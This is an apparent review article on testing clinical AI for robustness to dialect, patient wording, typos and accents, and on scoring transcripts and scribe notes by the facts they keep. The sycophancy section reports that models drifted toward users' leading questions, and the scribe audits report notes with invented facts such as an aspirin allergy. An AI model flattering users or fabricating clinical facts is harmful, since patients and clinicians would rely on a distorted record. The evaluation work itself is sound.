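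Software that "corrects" the caller's sentence might drop "been", which would make it sound as if the caller had stopped recently. Or it might write "I've been stopped from taking the warfarin", which would mean that someone else made the decision. Even without correction, the language model may not receive the full meaning, because transcripts don't normally show stress. The system should therefore ask when the caller stopped, even if it handles the dialect well.

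Other rules of the dialect also affect the meaning of what patients report. Negatives reinforce each other, so "I ain't took no warfarin" means the caller took none, but a reader who let the two negatives cancel out would conclude that they took some. "Be" can mark something that happens repeatedly, so "my chest be hurting" describes pain that keeps coming back, while "my chest hurting" describes pain now. A triage nurse would want to know which it is, and the standard "my chest hurts" could mean either.

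A dialect test therefore needs pairs like the two sentences about chest pain, which call for different records, as well as equivalent wordings.

### Conversion by rule and writing by speakers

Researchers can get test sentences in a dialect by converting standard English by rule, which is cheaper than paying speakers to rewrite every question. Multi-VALUE, a program that several research groups use, takes its rules from a database of English grammar around the world. Given "She is always studying", it can drop "is" ("She always studying") or use the "be" that marks a repeated action ("She always be studying").

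Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called ReDial for *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*. They paid 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 questions in their dialect, drawn from seven benchmarks of programming, maths, logic and planning. A second speaker checked that each version sounded natural, and people who didn't speak the dialect checked that the numbers and conditions were unchanged. The table gives the share of tasks that some of the models completed correctly.

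| Model | Standard English | African American English |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 89.2% | 86.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 81.0% |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 71.6% |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3% | 59.9% |

Every model did worse in the dialect, and the drop was statistically significant for all but Llama 3 8B. About four-fifths of GPT-4o's large loss came from the planning tasks, which ask how long a set of steps takes when some can run at the same time. Its score on those tasks fell from 78.3% to 31.2%. Prompting it to reason step by step removed most of the loss. Among the leading models, o1 had the smallest drop. It was an early model trained to reason at length, so it is probably the best guide here to current models, which also reason. But all the models tested date from 2024.

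Lin and colleagues then tested whether cheaper changes to the text would have given the same result. They measured how unfamiliar each version was to a model by its perplexity, which comes directly from the training loss:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}))

where n is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. For Llama 3.1 70B, the standard questions had a perplexity of 9.4 and the dialect versions 17.5. The researchers added typos to the standard questions until they were as unfamiliar as the dialect versions. The larger models still did worse on the dialect, so unfamiliarity alone does not explain the loss.

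The researchers also used conversion rules to add dialect grammar to the standard questions. Scores fell further as they added more features, but even the most heavily converted text lowered scores notably less than the speakers' own writing did. Part of the reason is that the speakers changed whole phrases. One replaced "encode the answer" with "wrap it up", which no grammar rule would produce. Such a phrase may also be less exact than the original, so some of the measured loss may come from vaguer instructions. A clinic would face both unfamiliar phrasing and vagueness, since callers choose their own words.

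GPT-4o sometimes misread the grammar. When an instruction began "you gon' write a python function" and then gave the function's name, the model took the words as a general statement and did not use the name.

Rules for converting text into dialect can also make a test too hard. In *DialectLLM*, Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues (2026) asked linguists who were native speakers of nine national varieties of English to judge text converted this way. The linguists found much of it exaggerated or out of date, such as an Irish version of a question that began "Thou have any tips". The database behind the rules covers only grammar, so the text also lacked local spelling and words, such as the Irish "hot press" for a linen closet.

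Language models that convert test sentences can delete times, which would be especially bad in a medical test. Earlier researchers had asked a language model to write an example for each conversion rule. For a rule about tenses, it turned "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum", dropping "yesterday". Models that followed the example then deleted times from other sentences. In the warfarin call, this would remove "Tuesday", and the tester would blame the clinic's system for missing a day that was never in the input. If a clinic can't afford to have dialect speakers write its test, it should at least have them read the converted sentences.

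### Six varieties of English

Rule-based conversion does allow much larger tests. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Multi-VALUE to convert questions from three benchmarks into six varieties of English. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions that people typed into Google, SciQ contains school science questions, and MMLU is the large multiple-choice exam. The answer options and any supporting passages stayed in standard English. The table shows GPT-4o mini's accuracy. It also shows the perplexity of the SciQ questions, measured with a separate model trained on web text.

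| Variety | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU | Perplexity (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 87.7% | 97.7% | 71.5% | about 47 |
| Chicano | 87.3% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 94 |
| Appalachian | 86.4% | 97.2% | 70.5% | 153 |
| Southern | 85.9% | 97.2% | 70.2% | 224 |
| African American | 85.9% | 97.0% | 69.7% | 241 |
| Indian | 85.4% | 96.5% | 68.9% | 493 |
| Singaporean | 84.6% | 96.1% | 68.7% | 1,196 |

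Accuracy was lower on less familiar varieties, but it fell far less than perplexity rose. The Singaporean versions had about 25 times the perplexity of the originals, yet accuracy on them was only 1.6 points lower. A tester can use perplexity to guess which dialects will reduce accuracy most, but it is a poor guide to the size of the drop.

Pan and colleagues report that accuracy fell by up to 20%, far more than anything in the table. For that figure, they counted only the questions that a model had answered correctly in standard English, so the score could only stay the same or fall. Google's small Gemma 2B had the largest reduction, on MMLU in Singaporean English, but its accuracy over all the MMLU questions was 34.1% in both standard and Singaporean English. It gained about as many right answers as it lost, and with four options per question, a model that scores 34% is guessing much of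 the time.

GPT-4o mini wasn't mostly guessing, but its answers also flipped in both directions. When the MMLU questions were changed to Singaporean English, it missed about 930 that it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered about 600 that it had previously missed. Its average fell by 2.8 points, although roughly 13% of its answers changed between right and wrong.

A few grammatical features caused much of the loss in performance. In several dialects "is it" can stand for "is there". When one question was changed to "is it a difference between maid of honour and chief bridesmaid", GPT-4o mini's answer changed from "no" to "yes". The same happened when "Can you drive with a beer in Texas?" became "Can y'all drive with a beer in Texas?" On the questions where they applied, these two features and omitting "is" or "are" before a noun each accounted for at least 45% of the total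 loss from the dialect. But the program that rewrote the questions used "y'all" in some that seem to address one person, where few speakers would use it, so that part of the result may not apply to real callers.

Newer models still have trouble telling varieties of English apart. In a test by Oh and colleagues, 17 models read conversations in nine varieties and had to name the variety or pick the reply that suited it. Even the best were right only about 70% of the time, and no model reached 40% for Canadian English. A caller's dialect matters to a clinic when the same word means different things. A British caller with a rash "under my pants" means underwear, while an American means trousers. Most clinics don't otherwise need a system that can name the dialect, and a model may understand a sentence perfectly without knowing where it comes from.

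### One illness in three voices

Patients also choose to mention different details from those in medical exam questions. Singh, Deka and Chennareddy (2026) tested the effect of this in *Same Illness, Different Voice*. They had a Gemini model retell each of 1,000 cases from a collection of US medical licensing questions in three voices: a clinician, a patient worried about money and work, and a patient who spoke in terms of family, tradition and bodily metaphor. A separate program checked that every original fact was still there, and three doctors who read 300 of the retellings found no facts missing or altered.

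The researchers then tested 12 open models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on the questions. On average, the models answered 63.5% correctly in the clinical voice, 54.6% in the voice of the patient worried about money and 53.1% in the voice of the more traditional patient. The error rate rose from 36.5% in the clinical voice to an average of 46.2% in the two patient voices, a 26% increase. All 12 models did worse with both patient voices. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the gap between the clinical and patient voices didn't measurably shrink with size.

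One case concerned a 53-year-old shopkeeper with Pick's disease, a dementia that changes behaviour and language. In the clinical version, he denied hallucinations, and 8 of 11 models chose the right diagnosis. In the traditional voice, he said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there," and 8 of the 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes hallucinations. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models read the metaphor as a symptom.

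That can't be the whole explanation. The other patient, the shopkeeper, said plainly that he wasn't "seeing things", and his retelling ended with the full text of the original case, yet 8 of the 11 models again chose Lewy body dementia. Something else in the patients' accounts must have misled them, such as the long descriptions of confusion and forgetting.

Apart from the change in voice, the retellings were more than twice as long as the clinical versions, about half did not give the patient's age as a number, and most added some detail that might matter to a doctor, such as a home remedy. Singh and colleagues checked whether these other differences explained the gap.

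| Cases compared | Questions | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 9.6 |
| No more than one relevant detail added in either patient's voice | 344 | 9.4 |
| Age given as a number in both | 299 | 8.5 |
| Both of these conditions | 106 | 6.5 |
| Original case copied in full at the end | 84 | 6.8 |

The last row is the most informative. It covers only the patient worried about money, for whom the overall gap was 8.9 points. The models were given every sentence of the original and still did worse, so missing facts can't explain the drop, although the extra material might have distracted them. Only 106 questions met both conditions, too few for a precise estimate (the plausible range is 2.6 to 10.5 points), but the results suggest that the missing ages and added details account for some of the gap but not most of it.

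The check on length is weaker. The gap was 9.4 points for the shorter half of the patients' accounts and 9.8 for the longer half. But even the shorter accounts were probably much longer than the clinical versions, so the check doesn't show how large the gap would be if the patient's and clinician's versions were the same length.

Singh and colleagues don't claim that style alone caused the errors. The Gemini model wrote the patients' accounts in the first person and at a much higher temperature than the clinical ones. It's also unclear how many patients talk like this. In the traditional voice, the shopkeeper says that the names of things hide from his tongue "like shy birds in a thicket". The doctors rated this voice the least realistic of the three, though they agreed little on the ratings. The study therefore shows that open models small enough for a hospital to run itself are sensitive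 to accounts of this kind. It didn't test any leading commercial model.

The models seemed to have much of the knowledge they needed, since the gap halved when they first rewrote the patient's account as a clinical case.

### Changing one thing at a time

Other researchers have made smaller changes, which makes it easier to see what causes an error. In *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?*, Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini reword 200 medical exam questions in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations, switching to the passive or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Entailment models, two language models and a doctor checked the 2,000 rewordings, and 1,761 passed.

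The researchers tested 16 open models with up to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model and the set of questions, 7% to 17% of the rewordings changed the answer. For 15% to 37% of the questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right. The lowest of those figures came from a model that got only 29% of the original questions right, so it was consistent partly because it gave wrong answers both before and after the rewording. Extra training on medical text made some models more stable and others less stable.

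Using everyday language and asking the question in a different form were among the most disruptive changes. Abbreviations and the passive voice did little harm. This ranking matters more to a clinic than the exact percentages, because patients use everyday language all the time. The percentages may be too high, because the researchers took each answer from the probabilities of the option letters. Hua and colleagues found that this method can exaggerate the effect of wording.

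Compressing a model can also change the result. Alkaeed and colleagues ran the main test on models stored at four bits per parameter, a common way to save memory. When they tested Llama 3.1 8B at its full 16 bits, the share of questions with a flip fell from 20% to 12% on one of the two question sets and didn't change on the other. A clinic should therefore test the version it will install.

In *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare*, Alkaeed (2026) reports that models cope well with synonyms but often fail when the sentence structure changes. Kostić and colleagues found the reverse. Their evidence is stronger, because Alkaeed tested older models such as GPT-3.5, and some of the words substituted in that study were not true synonyms. For example, "stethoscope" replaced "auscultation" (listening to body sounds).

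### Typos, tone and medical students

Patients' messages also contain typos, doubts and exclamations. In *The Medium Is the Message* (2025), Abinitha Gourabathina and colleagues found that typos, colourful language and cues about gender changed the care that language models recommended. In *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026), Yun, Kapoor and colleagues put the average shift in that study at 7–9%.

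A shift like this is easier to interpret if people read the same messages, as they did in *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had a small Llama model rewrite messages from cancer patients and posts from an online medical forum. It added words like "maybe" and "sort of" to some versions and words like "wow" and "really" to others. Four models and 36 medical students then decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they should come in, and whether they needed a test or referral. Three students read each version, and no student saw two versions of the same case.

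Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that tone and gender affected the models more than the students. They base this on mutual information between the decisions for the original and altered messages, which was higher for the students. This measure is a poor choice here because it is low whenever the answers hardly vary, and the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended tests or referrals.

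Suppose a model says "yes" to 98 of 100 messages and gives exactly the same answers to the altered versions. The mutual information between its two sets of answers is 0.14 bits. A student who says "yes" to half of the messages and then changes 10 answers, five in each direction, scores 0.53 bits. The student looks more stable, even though only the student changed any answers. So the students' higher scores don't establish that they were steadier, at least on those two decisions. A count of changed decisions, together with how often each reader says "yes", would be easier to trust.

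The models recommend tests for nearly everyone, which is a problem in itself. It makes them look consistent, and it could fill a clinic with people who didn't need to come.

In another part of the study, GPT-4 turned written cases into doctor-patient conversations and then summarized the conversations. The students recommended managing at home over 30% more often after reading the summaries than after reading the original cases, and recommended tests and referrals about 20% less. The models' recommendations barely changed. The summaries may have left out or played down something important. A test of only the model's decisions would miss this effect on the people who read its summaries.

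### Questions that lean one way

A worried patient may ask "Does this treatment not work?" while a hopeful one may ask "Does this treatment work?" If the evidence is the same, both answers should reach the same conclusion. Yun and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on questions about treatments from 368 medical reviews. They gave the models summaries of the relevant trials with each question and used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge which conclusion each answer supported.

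The two answers agreed 76.2% of the time when the researchers asked the same positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when one question was positive and the other negative. Agreement dropped in all eight models, but the overall drop of 4.2 percentage points is much smaller than the 23.8% disagreement when the same question was repeated. That disagreement came from chance variation in the answers and perhaps from mistakes by the judge.

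The effect was larger in four-turn conversations, in which the user kept pushing in one direction and finally thanked the model for advice it might not have given. In these, agreement was 78.4% for repeated conversations and 70.7% for opposed ones. Models may be going along with the user, a known tendency, rather than misunderstanding the question. Clinics therefore have reason to test whole conversations as well as single questions.

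Yun and colleagues also compared technical questions with plain ones. "Does treatment after surgery work for womb cancer?" is the plain version of a question about radiotherapy, chemotherapy and uterine carcinosarcoma. Answers to positively and negatively worded questions disagreed about as much in plain language as in technical language. This is reassuring, but the comparison was only within each style. A model could answer every plain question differently from its technical version and still produce this result. The models were also given the evidence, which may have helped because they didn't have to identify the relevant trials from a patient's words.

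These models, which date from late 2025, are the most capable in any of the medical tests described here. There is still little data on how well the leading models of late 2026 understand dialect or a patient's own account of an illness.

### Misreading a speaker and judging a speaker

A model can understand every word and still treat the speaker differently because of their dialect. In a 2024 *Nature* study, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues gave language models short texts in African American English and in standard English, and asked about the people who had written them. The texts never mentioned race, but the models linked African American English with more negative traits and less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they also convicted its speakers and sentenced them to death more often.

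The larger models understood the dialect better but showed more of this hidden prejudice, which a test of understanding alone would not have detected. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results don't show how common the problem is now.

To tell the two problems apart, a clinic needs to see the facts the system recorded as well as its decision. MedPerturb collected only decisions, so a change in its results could come from either problem. Suppose the "ain't took" caller and the "I stopped" caller have the same medical history. If the system records the wrong drug, status or date for either caller, it has misread the call. If it records the same correct facts for both but tells the nurse to ring the "ain't took" caller back later than the other, the problem is in the decision, and a better transcript would not help.

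## Scoring transcripts and notes by the facts they keep

To check whether a system misread a caller, a tester has to compare what the caller said with what the system wrote. Word error rate can be a badly misleading measure of the difference. In an invented example, a carer tells the clinic, "The patient is not taking warfarin", and two recognisers produce these transcripts.

| Transcript | Errors in 6 words | Errors after writing out contractions | Meaning |
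|---|---|---|---|
| "The patient is taking warfarin" | 1 (16.7%) | 1 (16.7%) | reversed |
| "Patient isn't taking warfarin" | 3 (50%) | 1 (16.7%) | kept |

The first transcript has one error, a missing "not". The second has three, because it drops "the" and has "isn't" where the carer said "is not", which counts as a substitution and a deletion. Its error score is therefore three times as high, although a nurse would understand it correctly. If the evaluator expands contractions before counting, the second transcript's only error is the missing "the", and the two tie. That is fairer to the harmless transcript, but a missing "not" still counts the same as a missing "the".

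The same error occurs in practice. In *Can the Administrative Loads of Physicians be Alleviated by AI-Facilitated Clinical Documentation?*, a doctor describes using an AI scribe, software that drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. Patients would sometimes say "I did not" and the scribe would record that they did, and the doctor "kept seeing that a lot".

### Word errors and clinical harm

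*WER is Unaware* (Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested how well word error rate tracks the harm an error could do. The study used 298 patient statements from 21 real follow-up calls after cataract surgery and 21 mock GP consultations. A commercial speech recogniser had made at least one mistake in each statement. Two eye doctors compared the patient's words with the transcript and rated whether the difference would change their understanding of the patient's condition, and if so, whether the clinical impact would be minimal or significant.

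The rank correlation between word error rate and the doctors' ratings was only 0.21, where 0 means no relationship. The best of the 28 automatic scores that Ellis and colleagues tried came from a small model that checks whether two sentences entail each other. Its correlation with the doctors' ratings was 0.42.

In one consultation, a doctor asked a patient with shallow breathing about swollen lips and a closing throat. The patient answered "Not throat", then described a feeling in the lips. The recogniser transcribed "Not throat" as "not so". The transcript of that answer had a word error rate of only 12%, but doctors rated the impact of the error as significant, because a closing throat can be a sign of a life-threatening allergic reaction. Another patient, asked about nausea, said "been feeling fine actually", which became "it's sitting fine actually". The word error rate was 33%, but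 the doctors saw no impact. The first transcript did better than the second on all 28 scores. Ellis and colleagues picked these two cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often the scores conflict with doctors' ratings.

The correlation would probably have been higher in an ordinary sample of calls. Ellis and colleagues left out error-free transcripts, which do no harm, and added some very poor ones, so that about half the words in the average transcript were wrong. The two doctors also disagreed on 21% of their first ratings, which limits how well any score could match them. The study shows only that, among transcripts with errors, the number of wrong words is a poor guide to whether the errors matter.

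A transcript can also have a low error rate and still change the meaning in many places. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, had Google's NotebookLM transcribe 12 practice consultations between medical students and people trained to play a patient. It lost or replaced only 3.3% of the words, but in a consultation of about 2,200 words, an average of 19 errors changed the meaning of a word or phrase. Medical terms accounted for 15% of the wrong words but 42% of the errors that changed meaning. All 12 consultations used the same scenario, so the figures might be quite different for another medical complaint.

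One remedy is to score the medical terms separately. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2025) compares ten systems on 200 dental records read aloud. Google's medical recogniser and an older version of Whisper had the same median word error rate, 11.0%, but Google's got 23.4% of clinical terms wrong and Whisper 16.1%. Whisper, however, invented text in 57 of the 200 transcripts, while Google's recogniser invented none. A buyer who saw only the word error rates would miss both differences.

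### Mistakes that read well

Any dentist would notice some of the errors in those dental transcripts, such as when one system transcribed "buccally" (towards the cheek) as "broccoli". Another error turned molar incisor hypomineralisation, in which teeth have too little mineral, into "hyper mineralization", which means the opposite but still looks like a dental term.

O'Kane and colleagues found that errors of this kind, such as an upper right canine becoming an upper left one, were hard to spot even when reviewing transcripts by hand. A sentence about the left canine is as fluent as one about the right, so the reader has to know which tooth the dentist meant. On clean recordings, 2% of the best system's transcripts contained at least one error that changed the clinical meaning, compared with 66% of the worst system's transcripts when there was background noise. The finding about hand review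 comes from the researchers' own checking, and they did not measure how many such errors a busy dentist would miss.

Recognisers tend to output likely words, so many of their mistakes fit the sentence. This makes proofreading the output for oddities a poor way to score a system. The tester needs to know what the speaker said before reading the output.

### A score built on critical facts

The tester starts with a transcript that a person has checked against the audio. A clinician's own note makes a bad answer key. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, and the averages were about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. Many were missing facts, some of which the clinician may have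 left out on purpose. Either way, a system that correctly recorded a missing fact could lose marks for inventing it.

The tester lists the critical facts from the checked transcript without looking at the system's output. Besides drug names and numbers, the list should cover negation and left and right, which Atiku and colleagues also report among the clinically significant recognition errors. The tester should also record whom each fact is about. Clinicians interviewed for *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* described drafts that attributed other people's history to the patient, including a spouse's transplant. A tester who had listed only "had a transplant" would mark such a note correct, but listing "the patient's husband had a transplant" would reveal the error.

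The tester then marks each fact as kept, omitted or changed. Invented facts are not on the list, so finding them means reading the output in the other direction and looking for a source for each critical statement. Suppose a caller says, "I stopped the warfarin Tuesday, and I'm allergic to penicillin", and the record reads "Warfarin, stopped Thursday. No leg swelling." (The call, the record and the weights are invented.)

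| What the caller said | What the record says | Mark | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| warfarin | warfarin | kept | 0 |
| stopped | stopped | kept | 0 |
| Tuesday | Thursday | changed | 3 |
| allergic to penicillin | nothing | omitted | 10 |
| nothing about swelling | no leg swelling | invented | 10 |

Two numbers summarise the call:

share of facts kept = facts kept ÷ facts on the list = 2 ÷ 4 = 50%

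harm score = sum of the weights = 3 + 10 + 10 = 23

The share of facts kept doesn't reflect the invented fact, which may be the most dangerous thing in the record. Leg swelling can be a sign of a clot, and a nurse who reads that the patient has none may not ask about it. If a call mentions two drugs, "stopped" counts as kept only if the record attaches it to the right drug.

The weights are a matter of judgement, so the clinic should write down the rules for setting them. When Fox and colleagues had two language models grade the importance of the same details without written rules, the models agreed barely more than they would by chance (0.18 on a scale where 1 is full agreement). With a written guide, agreement reached 0.66, although the second test also used a different pair of models and different details.

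The rules also have to fit the clinic's own patients. Ellis and colleagues used software to write grading instructions for a language model, and those instructions cite changing "once a day" to "twice a day" as an example of an error with minor impact. That may be right for many drugs, but someone who takes twice the prescribed warfarin could bleed dangerously.

The severity scale also matters, because with weights of 1, 2 and 3, three trivial errors count as much as one that could kill somebody. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, which compared seven scribes on eight acted consultations, scored severity on both a linear and an exponential scale. Whatever scale a clinic chooses, it should report the number of calls with a serious error separately, because they can be hard to see in a total score.

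All of these figures need to be broken down by speaker group, such as accent, dialect or speech disorder, and by who was talking. Most of what a clinic needs to record comes from the patient, but in Nolan and Burke's recordings, 7.2% of the patients' words were lost or replaced, compared with 1.9% of the students'. The overall rate of 3.3% was closer to the students' because they did three-quarters of the talking. The patients' speech had about as many meaning-changing errors per consultation (10) as the students' (9), but more than three times as many per word.

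Language models can do some of the marking. Ellis and colleagues used software to tune marking instructions for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then matched the doctors' final ratings on 90% of 50 new examples. The doctors' own first ratings matched the final ones on 94% and 80%. GPT-5 did much worse with the same instructions, so a clinic that changes the model has to check the marking again.

Models are much worse at noticing omitted facts than added or altered ones, so for now people should check notes for omissions. Fox and colleagues gave models pairs of notes that differed by one error and tested whether the models scored the flawed note lower. On this test, where 0.5 is chance, eight ways of setting up the judge got between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. Models did better when they listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for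 each one in the note, as in the procedure above. The two versions of this method that the researchers tested still caught only 25% and 37% of the notes with an omission, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of the notes without one.

### Accents in simulated consultations

The effect of accent can look quite different when notes are scored instead of words. Draper, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Clinical Summaries*, tested one AI scribe and counted the omissions, inaccuracies and hallucinations in its summaries. To vary communication style, trained actors played each of four consultations five times, with a different patient personality each time. The median was 3.5 errors for the extraverted patient and 1.5 for the conscientious one, but the differences between styles were not statistically significant.

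To test the effect of accent, the researchers turned corrected transcripts of five consultations into scripts, which synthetic voices read in American, Chinese, Indian, Irish and Scottish accents. Neither the patient's accent (p = 0.85) nor the doctor's (p = 0.98) had a significant effect on the total number of errors. Most of the errors were omissions.

The scribe recognised nearly all the words of speakers with a cleft palate, but far fewer from speakers with phonological impairment, who regularly replace or leave out certain sounds. The recordings were public and did not come from medical consultations, so Draper and colleagues could count the words recognised but could not test whether a note would keep the facts.

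Accent made no measurable difference here, although recognisers make far more word errors with some accents than with others. The clear synthetic voices help to explain this, as does the use of the same script for every accent, which removes any differences of dialect. O'Kane and colleagues likewise found that the narrator's accent had no effect on accuracy in clean recordings and a small effect once they added background noise. BMJ Future Health's *Impact of acoustic and informational noise on AI-generated clinical summaries* (2025) reports a notable rise in scribes' errors, especially omissions, when researchers added noise to consultations.

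A summary also uses only some of the words in a transcript, and the language model that writes it can correct some errors from context. The scribe's transcripts of accented speech contained mistakes, including lost word endings that affected negation. In *Accents Still Confuse AI*, Fatapour and colleagues found that two versions of Whisper made significantly more errors for non-native speakers, and that processing the transcripts with GPT-4o restored the lost accuracy.

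A small test can miss a real difference between accents. Suppose the true average is 2 errors per summary for one accent and 3 for another, and a tester has five summaries of each. The expected totals are 10 errors and 15. If both accents in fact had the same error rate, and errors occurred independently, 25 errors would split at least that unevenly by chance about 42% of the time. So a test of this size would usually miss a 50% increase in errors. Draper and colleagues' result makes a very large effect of accent unlikely in clean audio with this scribe, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect, or a large one on a bad phone line. Total errors also don't measure harm, since a missing detail about a headache counts as much as a missing "not".

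### Three scribes and 565 notes

The largest of these tests did take importance into account. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) audited three commercial scribes that had processed the same 142 consultations. These were mock UK GP appointments, US outpatient visits and scenarios that the researchers wrote. A language model searched the 565 notes twelve times, mostly for one known type of error at a time, and flagged 13,678 possible errors. It then removed those it classed as unimportant, which left 5,898.

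Two models from different companies then tried to refute each finding, with instructions to reject it if a rejection was defensible. A third model settled disagreements. After this, 618 findings remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one. Some findings describe the same mistake, and one way of grouping them gives about 265 distinct errors. A doctor on the research team upheld 20 of 21 findings drawn at random, and an independent doctor upheld all 12 in a separate sample.

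Many of the errors would look normal to a reader. A doctor prescribed up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, and the note gave half that dose. Cetraben, a skin cream, became cetirizine, an antihistamine tablet. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, and the note listed an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin from someone having a heart attack. Two of the scribes also recorded physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations.

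The products received no patient records, which partly explains why they invented names, sexes and dates. In one note the patient's name was "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. This figure is fairer for a clinic whose scribe can see the patient's details, but it assumes that this access would prevent all of these errors and cause no new ones.

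The audit's most useful result came when Fox and colleagues scored 115 of the notes, with their 1,295 possible errors, under different standards of review and compared the results.

| Reviewer and instructions | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, told to refute | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, told to refute | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with a third to settle disagreements | 10.3% | 27.8% |
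| Stricter model, asked what a reasonable reviewer would want corrected | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The same notes therefore have a failure rate of 28% or 97%, depending on the instructions to the reviewer, and neither is the true rate. The doctors' judgements give some reason to think that the strict standard misses real problems. Fox and colleagues showed the doctors the upheld candidates mixed with 13 rejected ones that the models had rated important, and the doctors considered all 13 genuine. But the doctors accepted almost everything they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree.

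Standards differ between published audits too. Medical Economics (2026) reports that doctors reviewed 356 notes from real visits and found omissions in 18% and hallucinations in 11.5%, yet 94.7% of the notes had no significant errors. Fox and colleagues found omissions in 15.4% of notes, a similar share. The two teams seem to disagree mainly about which errors are serious, and perhaps about how closely doctors read their own notes.

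Before comparing a vendor's error rate with anyone else's, a clinic should therefore ask how the vendor counted errors and whether a fact in the wrong part of the note counts as kept. Fox and colleagues examined 40 omissions that the models had rejected and found that 10 were rejected because the fact appeared somewhere else in the note. If a penicillin allergy appears only in a paragraph about the patient's childhood, the prescriber may never see it.

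### An interpreter's errors in the note

Sometimes the words that reach the scribe are already wrong. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) scripted five consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient or carer, with 20 deliberate mistakes in the interpreter's lines. Three medical students acted out the scripts, and two commercial scribes processed the recordings. One scribe's notes contained 11 of the 20 mistakes (55%) and the other's contained 12 (60%).

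Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words reached the two scribes' notes far more often (8 and 10 out of 10) than mistakes in interpreting the clinician's (3 and 2 out of 10). For example, a patient's itching throat became a burning throat in both notes. When the interpreter told a patient to take Tylenol every four hours, both scribes correctly recorded the clinician's instruction of every six, so nobody reading the notes would know that the patient had heard the wrong interval.

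A human note-taker who spoke no Spanish would also have written down the interpreter's version, so the scribes may have done no worse than a person. But the scribes also had the Spanish audio and could sometimes use it. One recorded a child's wheezing and a yellow crust on a rash, both of which the interpreter had left out. Rabotin and colleagues examined only the finished notes, so they could not tell whether the other errors came from poor recognition of the Spanish or from a language model that gave more weight to the English.

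Some cases were hard to score. A clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, and the interpreter asked only about the blood. The patient said no, and both notes recorded that the patient had neither. The researchers counted this as an interpreter error that had reached the notes. If this case and a similar one about hearing are not counted, the rates fall to 45% and 55%, which together means that mistakes got through on half of all the chances they had. Because there were only 20 scripted mistakes, two such decisions are enough to change the main result.

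The fact-based procedure counts the record of no black stools as an invented fact, because nobody had asked the patient about them. To catch this, the person listing the facts has to understand both languages and take the patient's answers from the Spanish. Someone working from the interpreter's English would have counted the burning throat as correct.

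## Testing with the people who will use the system

In most of the tests described so far, the designers decided in advance what the input would contain. An exam question includes every fact needed to answer it. For *From Fuzzy Speech to Medical Insight* (2025), Mama, Sheri and colleagues had a language model write rambling patient accounts, but even those started from a fixed list of symptoms.

Real callers decide what to mention. Someone who rings a clinic to move an appointment may not think it matters that they've stopped taking a tablet, or may spend a minute on a grandchild's cold before getting to it. Callers can also misunderstand the reply. Suppose the system says, "Don't take any more until a nurse rings you", about the warfarin, but the caller thinks it means the painkillers. The caller could come to harm even if every fact in the record is right.

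### Ten scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about symptoms. The randomised study, led from Oxford University and published in *Nature Medicine*, had 1,298 participants in the UK.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and revised them until they agreed on the best next step for each. The five options ran from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Each scenario also included irrelevant details about the patient's life and medical history, so participants had to work out what mattered.

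Three groups used a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (which searched the web before answering). The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Participants then chose a next step and named the conditions they had considered. Each group gave 600 responses.

The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

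| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition when given the full case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned a relevant condition when talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Chose the right next step when given the full case | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

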